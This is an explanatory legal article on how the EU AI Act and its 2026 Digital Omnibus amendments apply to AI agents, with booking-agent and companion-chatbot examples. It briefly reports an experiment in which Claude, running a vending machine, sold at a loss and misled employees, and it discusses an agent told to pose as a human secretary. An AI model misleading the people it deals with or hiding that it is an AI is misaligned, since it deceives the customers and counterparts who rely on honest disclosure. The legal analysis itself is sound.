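# How the EU AI Act applies to AI agents

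## How the EU AI Act is built and where AI agents fit in it

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its provisions take effect in stages that now run until August 2028, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved several of the dates.

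An AI agent is software, usually built on a general-purpose AI model, that takes in information and carries out actions such as sending messages or making purchases. The Act does not define AI agents or have a chapter on them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that the EU adopted it before agents came into wide use. Companies that make or use agents therefore fall under the Act's general rules, and most of the legal work is finding out which of those rules apply.

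Only the Act's articles and annexes are legally binding. The recitals, which are numbered explanations at the start of the Act, help courts interpret the articles. The Commission also publishes guidelines and answers to common questions, which are not binding but show how a regulator is likely to proceed. Law firms and academics publish their own interpretations, which sometimes differ from the Commission's on agents.

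### A product law with separate rules for models

The Act takes its method from EU product safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and lifts. Under that law, a manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements before selling it, documents the check and stays answerable for the product afterwards. The Act applies this scheme to AI systems it classes as high-risk, and it bans a short list of practices. Its duties therefore depend mainly on what the product is, which company supplies it and for what purpose. The Act has no rule on whether a purchase by an agent binds its principal (the person or organisation it acts for), which is a matter for contract law. The law firm Steptoe points out in *AI Agents* that data protection and cybersecurity law also already apply to agents.

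Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added a second set of rules, which covers general-purpose AI models (GPAI models). These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. A model is the trained component, and it becomes an AI system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface (recital 97).

An experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe illustrates the difference between a model and a system. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude a small office vending machine to run. Claude had to choose stock, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. It found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked, and once proposed to deliver products in person. In the Act's terms, Claude is the model, and the system is the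 shopkeeping agent, with its instructions and its means of ordering goods and talking to customers.

The provider of a model or system is whoever develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The Act also covers importers and distributors, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, but most of the obligations fall on providers and deployers. Suppose a newspaper in Dublin rented the shop agent from a start-up that had built it on Claude. Anthropic would be the provider of the model, the start-up the provider of the system and the newspaper the deployer. If Anthropic ran the agent in its own Dublin office, it would hold all three roles. An employee negotiating the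 price of a soft drink with the agent would hold none of them, and neither would a person who uses an agent at home to plan a holiday.

This division suits software whose behaviour the supplier can test before release. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it fits agents less well, because some risks appear only once a model is built into a particular agent, given particular tools and used in a particular workplace. The model's provider and the deployer depend on each other for information, since the provider knows the model best and the deployer knows the workplace best.

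The Act covers every provider that places a system or model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and every deployer in the EU. Under Article 2(1)(c), it also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if their system's output is used in the EU. Recital 22 explains this rule by reference to output intended for use in the EU, but an agent working for a client in Chicago might email a supplier in Milan without anyone having planned it. Neither the article nor the recital settles whether that email brings the client and the agent's provider under the Act.

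### The tiers, and why one agent can sit in several

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine practices that Article 5 prohibits, including harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerabilities, social scoring, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

Most of the Act's detailed requirements apply only to the next class, high-risk systems. A system can fall into this class if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as a machine or a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. It can also fall into this class if its provider intends it for a use in one of the eight areas of Annex III, which include education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, and the administration of justice.

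The third level consists of systems that carry transparency duties under Article 50. Broadly, these duties are to tell people that they are dealing with AI and to mark or label what it generates. All other systems count as minimal risk. For those, the Act requires little beyond "AI literacy", a general duty on providers and deployers to help their staff understand the AI they work with.

Most AI systems fall near the bottom of the Act's risk pyramid. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in answer to a *Parliamentary question* from 2024 that the Act's main obligations do not apply to the vast majority of AI systems. The duties for GPAI models are separate from the pyramid. They apply to the model's provider regardless of what others build with the model, and they are heavier for models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, which the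 Act identifies partly by the amount of computing used to train them.

A system can fall into more than one level of the pyramid, because each of the Act's lists has its own test, and a system that meets several tests is subject to several sets of duties. For example, an agent that interviews job applicants by voice and ranks them is high-risk, because selecting applicants is an Annex III use. Article 50 also applies, because the agent talks to people. If it runs on one of the most capable models, that model's provider has duties regarding systemic risk. If the employer later used the same agent to infer its staff's emotions from their voices, that would probably be a prohibited practice, since the only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. Gardhouse and colleagues treat this overlap as normal for agents, because agents combine a model, tools and instructions.

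Annex III does not list stocking a vending machine or setting its prices. If Anthropic's agent had served an office in the EU after August 2026, its provider would have had to make sure that customers knew they were dealing with AI. The Act would have required little else of the system, even though the agent misled employees and lost money. The Act sorts systems into tiers by use, so an agent that acts alone for weeks can fall into a lower tier than a simple program that scores exam papers.

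Gardhouse and colleagues see a deeper mismatch. They read the Act as assuming that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that distinct human actors can divide responsibility for it. Agents make all three assumptions harder to sustain. This hardly matters for an agent that runs a vending machine, and light regulation may well be the right outcome there. The criticism has more force for an agent with access to a company's bank account and servers, because general office work, like selling soft drinks, is not on the Annex III list.

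### The definition of an AI system, applied to an agent

The bans, the high-risk requirements and the Article 50 duties all concern AI systems. If an agent were not an AI system, only the rules for the model inside it would apply. The first test for any agent is therefore whether it meets the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1).

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret that provision. *How to define an AI System under the AI Act*, a paper by the confederation of data protection organisations CEDPO, says the guidelines call for applying the definition flexibly rather than mechanically. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say.

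Any software agent is a "machine-based system", the first element of the definition. The system must also be designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which Recital 12 explains as some degree of independence of action from human involvement. The definition sets no upper limit on autonomy, so an agent that works unsupervised for a month meets this element just as a chatbot does, and its extra autonomy does not put it in a separate legal class.

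Next, the system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes this optional, so an agent can meet the definition whether or not it learns after deployment.

The system must also pursue "explicit or implicit objectives". The vending agent had an explicit one, to make a profit. Recital 12 adds that a system's objectives can differ from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider has specified. This can easily happen with agents, since a provider may sell an assistant for general office work while whoever types the instruction sets the goal for a particular task.

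The key part of the definition is that an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". As the law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), inference means producing output without being bound solely by rules that humans have written. A program that copies invoice numbers from emails into a spreadsheet, following steps that a programmer fixed in advance, therefore falls outside the Act even if its seller calls it an agent. An agent that uses a language model easily meets this part of the definition, because nobody wrote down in advance how it should answer, for example, a supplier who has run out of stock.

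The system's outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", must be able to "influence physical or virtual environments". An agent's order for lemonade influences both, because it changes a record in the supplier's database and, a few days later, the stock on a shelf.

### The Commission's answer and the objection about actions

The European Commission takes the view that the Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a GPAI model are enough to cover agents, so agents are not a separate category. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on the Commission's help site for the Act, describes an agent as something that processes input from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment, such as issuing function calls (structured requests from a model to another program). According to the entry, an agent will typically contain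 a GPAI model, and it will be an AI system because it usually has some form of interface.

The entry then covers the rules that follow, starting with the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities. The Commission adds that complying with these bans may require safeguards in an agent's design. It also notes that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as one with systemic risk. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, and explains that it says "typically" because people use "AI agent" for such different things that a more precise statement is difficult.

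Some in the European Parliament were not satisfied with this approach. In September 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament, had asked the Commission how the Act would regulate agents and whether it would produce a dedicated strategy. Lagodinsky cited the risks of autonomous operation, interaction between systems, and misuse. Virkkunen replied with initial views, and two months later Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that her reply had raised doubts about whether agents always qualify as AI systems. Lagodinsky asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that the Act's definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions. In April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), Virkkunen said that agents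 "mainly" have elements of general-purpose AI systems and that the transparency rules for generative AI also apply. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, was still assessing the new risks.

Article 3(1) lists outputs, and an agent's distinctive trait is that it acts, but the argument that agents therefore escape the Act looks weak. The words "such as" leave the list open, and "decisions" is already on it. Recital 12 also explains autonomy in terms of independent action. In practice, a language model produces text, some of that text takes the form of a function call, and ordinary software carries out the call. On this account, every action of such an agent begins as an output, and the requirement that outputs can influence an environment describes what happens next. No court has ruled on the point, and the Commission's entry does not set out this reasoning. The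 entry relies on the presence of an interface, which shows that the agent is more than a bare model but does not address the distinction between outputs and actions.

Lagodinsky's worry is better founded for the Act's duties than for its definition. Several duties assume that someone can inspect a system's outputs one at a time. Article 15, for example, requires high-risk systems to be accurate, and Gardhouse and colleagues observe that accuracy needs a clear standard of right and wrong. Image classification has such a standard, but nobody has agreed on one for an agent that spends two weeks negotiating with suppliers. An agent can clearly fall within the Act and still do most of its damage in ways that the applicable requirements barely describe.

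### What changes when a company sells its product as an autonomous agent

Calling a product an "autonomous agent" does not place it in any tier of the Act. The scripted invoice program is still outside the Act if it is sold under that name, and an agent with a language model is still covered if its maker calls it a workflow tool. The law firm Hogan Lovells gives similar advice on competition and consumer law, where the terms "chatbot", "virtual assistant" and "agent" are just as unsettled. It says the analysis should depend on what the service does in practice.

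Advertising still has legal effects because it helps determine a system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use for which the provider intends the system, including what the provider specifies in the instructions for use, promotional and sales material, public statements and technical documentation. Suppose two companies sell office agents built from the same code. One advertises that its agent drafts emails and books meeting rooms. The other also advertises that its agent shortlists job applicants, which is an intended purpose listed in Annex III, so its agent is a high-risk system. A claim about autonomy, such as "runs your office while you sleep", is harder to classify because it names no particular use, but a regulator could read it together with the rest of the material as evidence of what the provider intended.

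It is disputed how far a provider can influence whether an agent counts as high-risk by carefully wording its purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether authorities may go beyond the stated purpose and consider how people actually use the agent. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a disclaimer alone would carry little weight if the provider's other material points towards high-risk uses.

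Some of the Act's rules depend on more than a system's intended purpose. Whether Article 50 applies depends largely on what a system does, such as interacting with people. One of the newest bans covers AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent. It applies even if the provider never meant the system for this, as long as such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. An agent that can call an image generator may therefore fall under the ban even if it is marketed for other uses.

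### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus on AI

Under the original Act, most high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready, and neither were many of the national authorities. It did so in the Digital Omnibus, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The table gives the current dates.

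| Date | What starts to apply | Relevance for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, scope, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions | The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities cover every agent |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new GPAI models; rules on authorities and most penalties | Reaches the model inside the agent |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Article 50 | Transparency duties for agents that deal with people or generate content |
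| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking generated content | The grace period covered systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply | Agents that still run on older models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses | Agents for hiring, credit scoring, education and similar uses |
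| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I | Agents that serve as safety components, for example in medical devices |

As of early December 2026, an agent sold in the EU is subject to the bans and to Article 50. The provider of its model also has duties, unless the model is an older one still in its transition period. The high-risk requirements are a year away at the earliest.

The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems, including agents, that were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the Omnibus clarifies that if one unit was lawfully on the market before that date, all later units of the same type and model are exempt too, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Providers revise agents often, and some replace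 the underlying model several times a year, so their exemption may not last long. The Omnibus contains no test for whether a new model alone counts as a significant change.

The Omnibus made several other substantive changes to the Act. It softened the AI literacy duty, so companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. It narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. The AI Office also gained sole authority over many systems whose provider makes the underlying model, as is the case for many of the best-known agents.

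For agents, the change to Article 25 may matter most in practice. A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. The original provider must now supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A maker of general office agents therefore has good reason to prohibit such changes in its terms, and a customer who makes them anyway will have to meet the requirements without the maker's help.

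Codes of practice are voluntary documents by which companies can show that they comply. According to Recital 41 of the Omnibus, these codes have limited legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity with the Act, although providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital corrects a common assumption, which appears in Gardhouse and colleagues, that following the code for GPAI models brings such a presumption.

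In the same regulation, the European Union amended Article 3, which lists the Act's definitions. It rewrote the definition of a safety component and added two definitions on company size. It did not change the 2024 definition of an AI system or add one for agents.

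## A booking agent that phones and emails strangers

An agent that books tables and appointments is not on the Act's high-risk list, so the main rules for it are the transparency duties in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50(1), providers must design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI.

Suppose Marta Duarte, who lives in Lisbon, subscribes to such an agent. She asks it to book a table for six on Friday evening, move that afternoon's physiotherapy appointment, and arrange a taxi to the restaurant. The agent looks for free tables on the restaurant's website, emails the restaurant to ask about a large one, and phones the clinic. It passes the taxi booking to another company's agent, which texts a driver. Marta's agent then reports back to her.

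The duty in Article 50(1) falls on the agent's provider. Marta has no duties as a private user. A travel agency that used the agent for clients would have none under Article 50(1), because that paragraph does not bind deployers. Releasing an agent under an open-source licence does not exempt its provider. A developer who publishes only a component, such as a library for placing phone calls, is exempt, and so is the maker of the underlying model unless it also supplies the agent.

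### The guidelines and their legal status

Article 50(1) is short and does not mention agents. The European Commission gives more detail in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). It put an earlier version, *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, out for consultation in May 2026 and released the final text on 20 July, thirteen days before Article 50 took effect. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), noted that the final version has specific wording on AI agents.

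That version had not yet been formally adopted. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the decision of 20 July approved only the content of the guidelines. Formal adoption was to follow once all the language versions were ready, and the guidelines would apply only from then. The download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), was last updated on 5 November 2026. The Commission writes there that it has adopted the guidelines, and it offers them in every official EU language except Romanian. This is consistent with formal adoption in early November, but the page gives only the July publication date and no adoption date.

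The guidelines are not binding even after adoption, but the Commission intends them to shape how national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains in *EU AI Act Update*.

### Which steps Article 50(1) covers

According to the European Commission, Article 50(1) applies only if four conditions are met: there is an AI system, its provider intends it to interact, the interaction is direct, and the other party is a natural person, meaning a human being. Interaction is a two-way exchange that either side can start, and one message with one reply is enough. It is direct if the AI system itself communicates with the person, typically in real time or close to it.

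Marta's typed instruction meets all four conditions, since the Commission counts the person who instructs an agent among the people the agent must inform. The Act makes an exception where it is obvious that the person is interacting with an AI, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly.

When the agent requests the restaurant's web page and reads the list of free tables, no person is on the other side, so Article 50(1) does not apply. It would apply if the agent opened a chat window on the site and an employee answered. If the agent asks for a high chair in the special requests box of a booking form, a waiter will probably read the note but may never answer it, and it is unclear whether that counts as an exchange. A cautious provider would have the agent identify itself in the note.

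The rule covers the email to the restaurant. The manager may take hours to reply, which is hard to call near real time, but the Commission lists email among the means of interaction, and one of its examples of proper disclosure is an agent's email with an AI label at the top. The rule applies even though the manager is writing on behalf of a company, because the guidelines expressly include people who represent a legal entity.

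The phone call to the clinic is the clearest case, because the receptionist speaks directly with the agent. If the receptionist hands the phone to a physiotherapist, the agent has to identify itself again, because this is its first interaction with the physiotherapist.

The European Commission's exclusion for backend calls between AI systems does not cover the request to the taxi agent, because it applies only to calls whose output is not meant to reach a person, and the taxi agent will text a driver. In July the Commission added that the rules for agents extend to chains in which one agent works through another that deals with people. This is a broad reading of "directly", since Marta's agent never contacts the driver. The Commission's examples of indirect contact all have a human intermediary, such as a customer service employee who uses an AI tool to write replies, and it does not treat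 a second agent the same way.

In practice, the taxi agent's provider has to make sure the text message identifies its sender as AI. For the driver to learn who wants the taxi, Marta's agent has to pass on her name. The guidelines do not explain how the two providers should divide this work, or which of them is at fault if the taxi agent leaves out her name.

Article 50(1) applies again when the agent reports to Marta. The Commission wants agents to disclose that they are AI systems to the person instructing them at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation, reporting and validation. These steps include moments when the agent relies on another AI system's output instead of a person's answer. Taken literally, this means Marta's agent should tell her again that it is an AI system, which she already knows. She would learn more if it told her that the restaurant's manager had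 confirmed the table but only another AI system had confirmed the taxi. The guidelines do not clearly require this, but it would serve their stated aim of preventing overreliance on AI.

The restaurant might also get an email from an agent that a provider sells only in the United States. In the Commission's view, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use of a system's output in the EU should not by itself bring such a provider under Article 50. This partly settles the earlier case of the unplanned email from Chicago to Milan. A provider that advertises restaurant bookings in Europe would struggle to argue that the same email was unforeseeable.

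### Messages that a person reviews

The European Commission treats AI-written messages as outside Article 50(1) if people have properly reviewed them and send them "as the main interlocutors". Marta's email to the restaurant qualifies if she asks the agent for a draft, corrects it, sends it from her own account and deals with the reply. If she instead taps "approve" on a notification and the agent sends the email and answers the reply, the restaurant is corresponding with the agent, which must identify itself.

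Marta might read the draft carefully and approve it, but leave the rest of the conversation to the agent. The agent probably still has to disclose that it is an AI, because Marta is not the main interlocutor. If she later writes some of the replies herself, only the agent's replies require disclosure.

The Commission does not define a proper review for this purpose, but it does define human review for a different duty, the labelling of AI-generated text on matters of public interest. According to its Q&A, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a review counts only if someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text, so spell-checking and other formal checks are not enough. An authority could reasonably apply the same test to an agent's emails, although reviewing a dinner booking takes no special expertise.

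This exemption for reviewed messages was added after the May draft, along with a warning that the mere possibility of human review must not be used to get around the disclosure duty. Without the warning, a provider could have added an "approve" button to every message and argued that its agent never dealt with anyone directly.

### Building disclosure into the agent

The provider of a booking agent cannot list in advance everyone the agent will contact. In the May draft, the European Commission asked providers in this position to instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a person was likely. Under the July text, the provider should also design the agent "at the architecture level" to do so in every situation where contact with a person is reasonably likely.

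An instruction is text that the model receives before it starts work, and models do not always follow it. A model might leave out the disclosure because the user asked for a shorter email. An architectural solution relies on the ordinary software around the model. The program that sends the emails could insert a fixed line at the top of each one, and the telephone program could play a fixed sentence before the model speaks. The guidelines do not prescribe either technique, so providers can choose their own.

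A built-in disclosure also helps when a user would prefer concealment. Marta might tell the agent to pose as her secretary because she thinks the clinic will be more helpful to a human caller. Under the July guidelines, providers must ensure that the system discloses it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is, or when the conversation suggests that the person is likely to be confused about this. In May the Commission had only encouraged this.

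Another change, more open to dispute, is that the May draft covered agents "designed to interact" with people, whereas the July text covers agents "capable of interacting" with them. The Act itself uses "intended". The difference does not affect Marta's agent, whose provider advertises that it makes phone calls. It could affect a coding agent with a web browser, which might fill in a stranger's contact form even though its provider never meant it to write to anyone. The European Commission lists coding agents that can interact directly with people among the systems covered. The provider could argue that the Act, which is the binding text, covers only the interactions the provider intended, and the guidelines do not address that argument.

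### When and in what form the agent must disclose

Under Article 50(5), people must receive the information clearly and distinguishably, at the latest when they first interact with the system, and in line with the accessibility rules that apply to the product. The European Commission considers information clear if it is noticeable and easy to understand, and distinguishable if people can easily tell it apart from its surroundings. The disclosure therefore belongs at the top of the email, not in grey type below the signature.

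Within these limits providers can choose the technique. The Commission suggests a plain-language label or an opening sentence for text, and an explicit spoken statement at the start of a phone call. It also names several techniques that are insufficient when a provider uses them alone:

- a disclosure found only in terms and conditions, a linked page or documentation;
- a watermark or metadata that people cannot perceive during the interaction;
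- an ambiguous word such as "assistant", or a human-like presentation that may mislead;
- a general notice that a website's services use AI;
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs", which refers to large language models without explaining what this means for the user;
- a tone or other sound without words.

The table applies these criteria to some invented disclosures. No authority has approved the wording.

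| Situation | Disclosure | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the restaurant | First line: "This message comes from an AI agent acting for Marta Duarte." | Passes |
| Email to the restaurant | Signature: "Marta's assistant" | Fails, because an assistant could be a person |
| Email to the restaurant | Footer: "See our terms for information about our technology" | Fails, because the reader has to look elsewhere |
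| Call to the clinic | "Hello, I am an AI system calling on behalf of Marta Duarte." | Passes |
| Call to the clinic | A chime, then "Hi, this is Ana, calling for Marta Duarte." | Fails, because the chime explains nothing and the name suggests a person |
| Call to the clinic | "Hello, this is an AI system. I would like to move an appointment." | Meets the wording of Article 50(1), but the guidelines also ask for the principal |
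| Text message to the driver | "AI agent booking for Marta Duarte: can you collect her at 19:30?" | Passes |
| Report to Marta | "AI agent's report: the restaurant's manager confirmed your table. The taxi confirmation came from another AI system." | Passes, and gives more detail than the guidelines clearly require |

The European Commission considers one prominent notice before the first interaction with each person enough in most cases. It expects periodic reminders in riskier contexts, including health advice, complaints handling and long conversations with people in distress. Moving an appointment is not health advice, so the call to the clinic should need only the opening statement, unless an interruption leaves the receptionist unsure who is on the line. The Commission also expects reminders where people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and in control of them, which is why it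 asks agents to disclose themselves to users like Marta at key steps.

The Commission also warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear too often. If the agent opened every progress report to Marta with the same sentence about being AI, she would soon skip that sentence. A permanent label in the app, together with a specific notice when she has to authorise something, would probably work better and seems compatible with the guidelines.

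An agent that phones a restaurant manager is talking to a professional, but one that phones private households may reach a child or an elderly person. If that is reasonably likely, the provider has to adapt the disclosure for them, and a disclosure that may reach children must be easy for them to understand.

### Whether the agent must name its principal

The European Commission writes in its July guidelines that agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". It says this is needed for transparency about the origin of an agent's actions, the delegation of authority and accountability for the consequences. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn that they "are interacting with an AI system", and does not mention the person an agent acts for.

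The rule's purpose is the best argument for the Commission's reading. Under Recital 132, disclosure should help people make informed decisions and decide how far to trust the system. A restaurant that holds a table for six on a Friday takes a risk, and it cannot judge that risk just from knowing that software sent the request. The clinic's receptionist needs to know whether the patient or somebody else wants to move the appointment. The Commission also lists impersonation and fraud among the risks that Article 50 is meant to reduce, and an agent that conceals its principal could be useful for both.

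The wording of the Act and other parts of the guidelines suggest that the agent does not have to identify its principal. When the Commission describes what the notification must say, it asks only for information about the "artificial, non-human nature" of the counterpart. One of its model sentences is "This is an AI-powered assistant", which names nobody. The Commission's answers to common questions do not mention the principal either. The requirement was also missing from the May draft, so the companies and organisations that commented on the draft could not respond to it.

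Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a trader who phones a consumer to conclude a contract must give its identity at the start of the call and, where applicable, the identity of the person on whose behalf it is calling. EU lawmakers did not include a similar duty in Article 50(1).

Naming the principal also raises a privacy problem. People often phone a shop to ask about a price without giving their name. If an agent had to name its principal to every stranger, Marta would reveal more about herself by using an agent than by making the call. The guidelines do not specify whether "an AI agent acting for a private customer" would be enough. A travel agency's agent that books for a client arguably acts for both, and the guidelines do not specify whom it should name.

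The textual argument looks stronger. A rule's purpose can help a court interpret an unclear phrase, but Article 50(1) contains no unclear phrase that could be read to require naming the principal. A provider whose agent says it is AI but doesn't name its principal has probably complied with the Act, though not with the guidelines. Most providers will have little reason to test this, because a restaurant or clinic needs a name for the booking anyway. A provider whose agent omits the principal may also have to defend that choice to an authority that follows the Commission's guidelines.

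Anyone could instruct an agent to call on behalf of Marta Duarte, so naming a principal does not prove that the agent has that person's authority. The European Commission therefore suggests that agents disclose their identity in a verifiable way where feasible. It mentions the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an official app for storing electronic credentials, which could hold proof of an agent's identity and authorisations. This might work well between two agents or on a website, but it is less clear how a receptionist would check the credential during a phone call.

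### Machine-readable marks on the agent's output

Article 50(2) separately requires providers of AI systems that generate text, audio, images or video to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to give people who come across it a way to detect that it is AI-generated. The email needs this mark as well as the visible line at the top, which does not satisfy Article 50(2) by itself. The line is still needed to satisfy Article 50(1), because the restaurant manager cannot see a hidden mark.

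According to the European Commission, an agent's output needs a mark only if people are meant to perceive it. The text of the email to the restaurant needs one, and so does the report to Marta, including any summary of the manager's reply. The agent's request to the restaurant's website doesn't need a mark, because nobody is meant to read it. Neither do the model's intermediate reasoning while it plans the task and messages that stay between the two agents. Source code is exempt even when it contains comments in ordinary language, as are very short outputs such as single words and labels. A calendar entry that reads "Physio 15:00" would probably count as a very short output.

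Whether an email needs a mark also depends on what the agent contributed to it. If Marta writes the email herself and the agent corrects the grammar, the email needs no mark, because Article 50(2) exempts standard editing. The Commission applies the same exemption to translations, so the agent could translate her Portuguese email into French without marking it. If the agent rewrote the email and changed its style, structure and meaning, the marking duty would apply.

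The agent's voice on the phone is synthetic audio, so the marking requirement covers it in principle. The Commission allows an exemption for real-time content, such as video games and virtual reality, that people consume immediately and nobody records, if marking is not technically feasible and the listeners know that the content is AI-generated. A phone call might also qualify, but many businesses record their calls, and a provider cannot easily know which ones do.

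The marks can take forms such as watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin, and logs or fingerprints that let the provider recognise its own output. The Act requires the provider's solution to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Short emails are hard to mark because metadata disappears when someone copies the text into another program, and a watermark in the choice of words needs a fair amount of text before software can detect it reliably. The provider of Marta's agent may use a marking method built in by the maker of the underlying model, but the provider remains responsible for showing that the method complies.

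### The Code of Practice and the end of the grace period

Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which is separate from the GPAI Code of Practice. It covers the marking duty in Article 50(2) and the labelling of deepfakes and certain published texts under Article 50(4). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both assessed it as adequate. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that the Code generally requires providers to use several layers of machine-readable marking. The guidelines are less strict on this point, as a single technique may be enough if it meets the legal standard.

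Signing the Code mainly changes how a company shows that it complies. The European Commission says authorities will focus on whether signatories have carried out the Code's measures. A company that does not sign has to justify its own methods, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures, and can expect more requests for information. A signatory that opts out of a section loses the benefit of signing for that section.

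The Code does not cover Article 50(1), so the provider has only the Act and the guidelines to work from when writing the opening sentence of the call to the clinic.

The grace period for marking, which covered systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, ended on 2 December. It did not apply to Article 50(1). If the provider of Marta's agent launched it in the spring of 2026, the agent had to identify itself on the phone from 2 August, but its emails could go out without machine-readable marks for another four months. The provider does not have to go back and mark emails the agent wrote before August.

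## A companion chatbot that presents itself as a person

Seeming human is part of a companion app's product, whereas a booking agent can identify itself as AI and still book the table. Suppose a company in Berlin sells an app with a single character, Nora, who has the face of a woman of about thirty, a natural voice, and a life story that includes a childhood in Ghent and a career as a psychologist. The chatbot remembers past conversations, writes to users unprompted, and can buy film tickets or virtual gifts with a stored bank card. Jonas, who is 34 and has recently moved to a new city, talks to it every evening.

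The Act does not forbid chatbots from having a human name, face or voice. The disclosure duty in Article 50(1) still applies, and the European Commission lists AI companions among the systems covered. Two of the Act's bans also limit what the chatbot may do to its users, even if they know it is an AI.

### The exception for obvious cases

The company might argue that it doesn't have to tell Jonas he is talking to an AI, because he found Nora in an app store under "AI companions". Article 50(1) makes an exception where the interaction with AI is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and the context of use. The provider has to show that the exception applies.

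The European Commission bases this imaginary person on the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. To apply the standard, the provider first works out who is likely to use the system, including people outside its target group whose use it can reasonably foresee. It then asks how well-informed, observant and circumspect an average member of that audience is. Nora's company may aim at adults, but if a fourteen-year-old can get in by typing a false date of birth, teenagers probably belong to the foreseeable audience. The company may expect less of the average user if the audience includes teenagers, elderly people or people with disabilities, and more if it consists only of professionals.

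The provider then has to judge whether this average person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. A robotic voice or visible machinery makes it more obvious. Nora has a human-sounding voice, a profile picture of a person and highly personal conversations, all of which make it less obvious. The Commission adds that people who know chatbots exist may not recognise one when they talk to it. It would limit the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left".

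Its examples of obvious cases include coding assistants open only to professional developers, internal assistants for trained staff, diagnostic tools for health professionals, AI in home appliances, and computer-controlled characters in single-player games. Its examples of non-obvious cases are a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal, realistic human avatars in virtual reality, and helpdesk chatbots whose replies users may mistake for a person's.

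The game character is most similar to Nora. The Commission exempts it because the game makes clear to all players, including vulnerable ones, that no other person can take part. Nora's app looks like a messaging service, where the other party is normally human. The same character in an obviously fictional story game would have a better claim to the exception.

The guidelines seem to go further than the Act on vulnerable users. Under a test based on an average person, the exception can apply even if some users are fooled. But the Commission says a provider cannot rely on the exception if the public can access the system and that public includes vulnerable people for whom it is less obvious that they are interacting with AI. Recital 132 asks providers to consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but that request concerns how providers carry out the duty, not whether they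 are exempt from it. A provider could challenge the Commission's reading on this ground, but Nora's company would gain little because its app would probably fail the average-person test too.

Consumer law may require disclosure even where the exception applies. According to the Commission, the fact that a companion runs on AI may be an essential characteristic of the service, and a trader must disclose such characteristics before the consumer is bound by a contract.

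### Reminders, honest answers and wording for children

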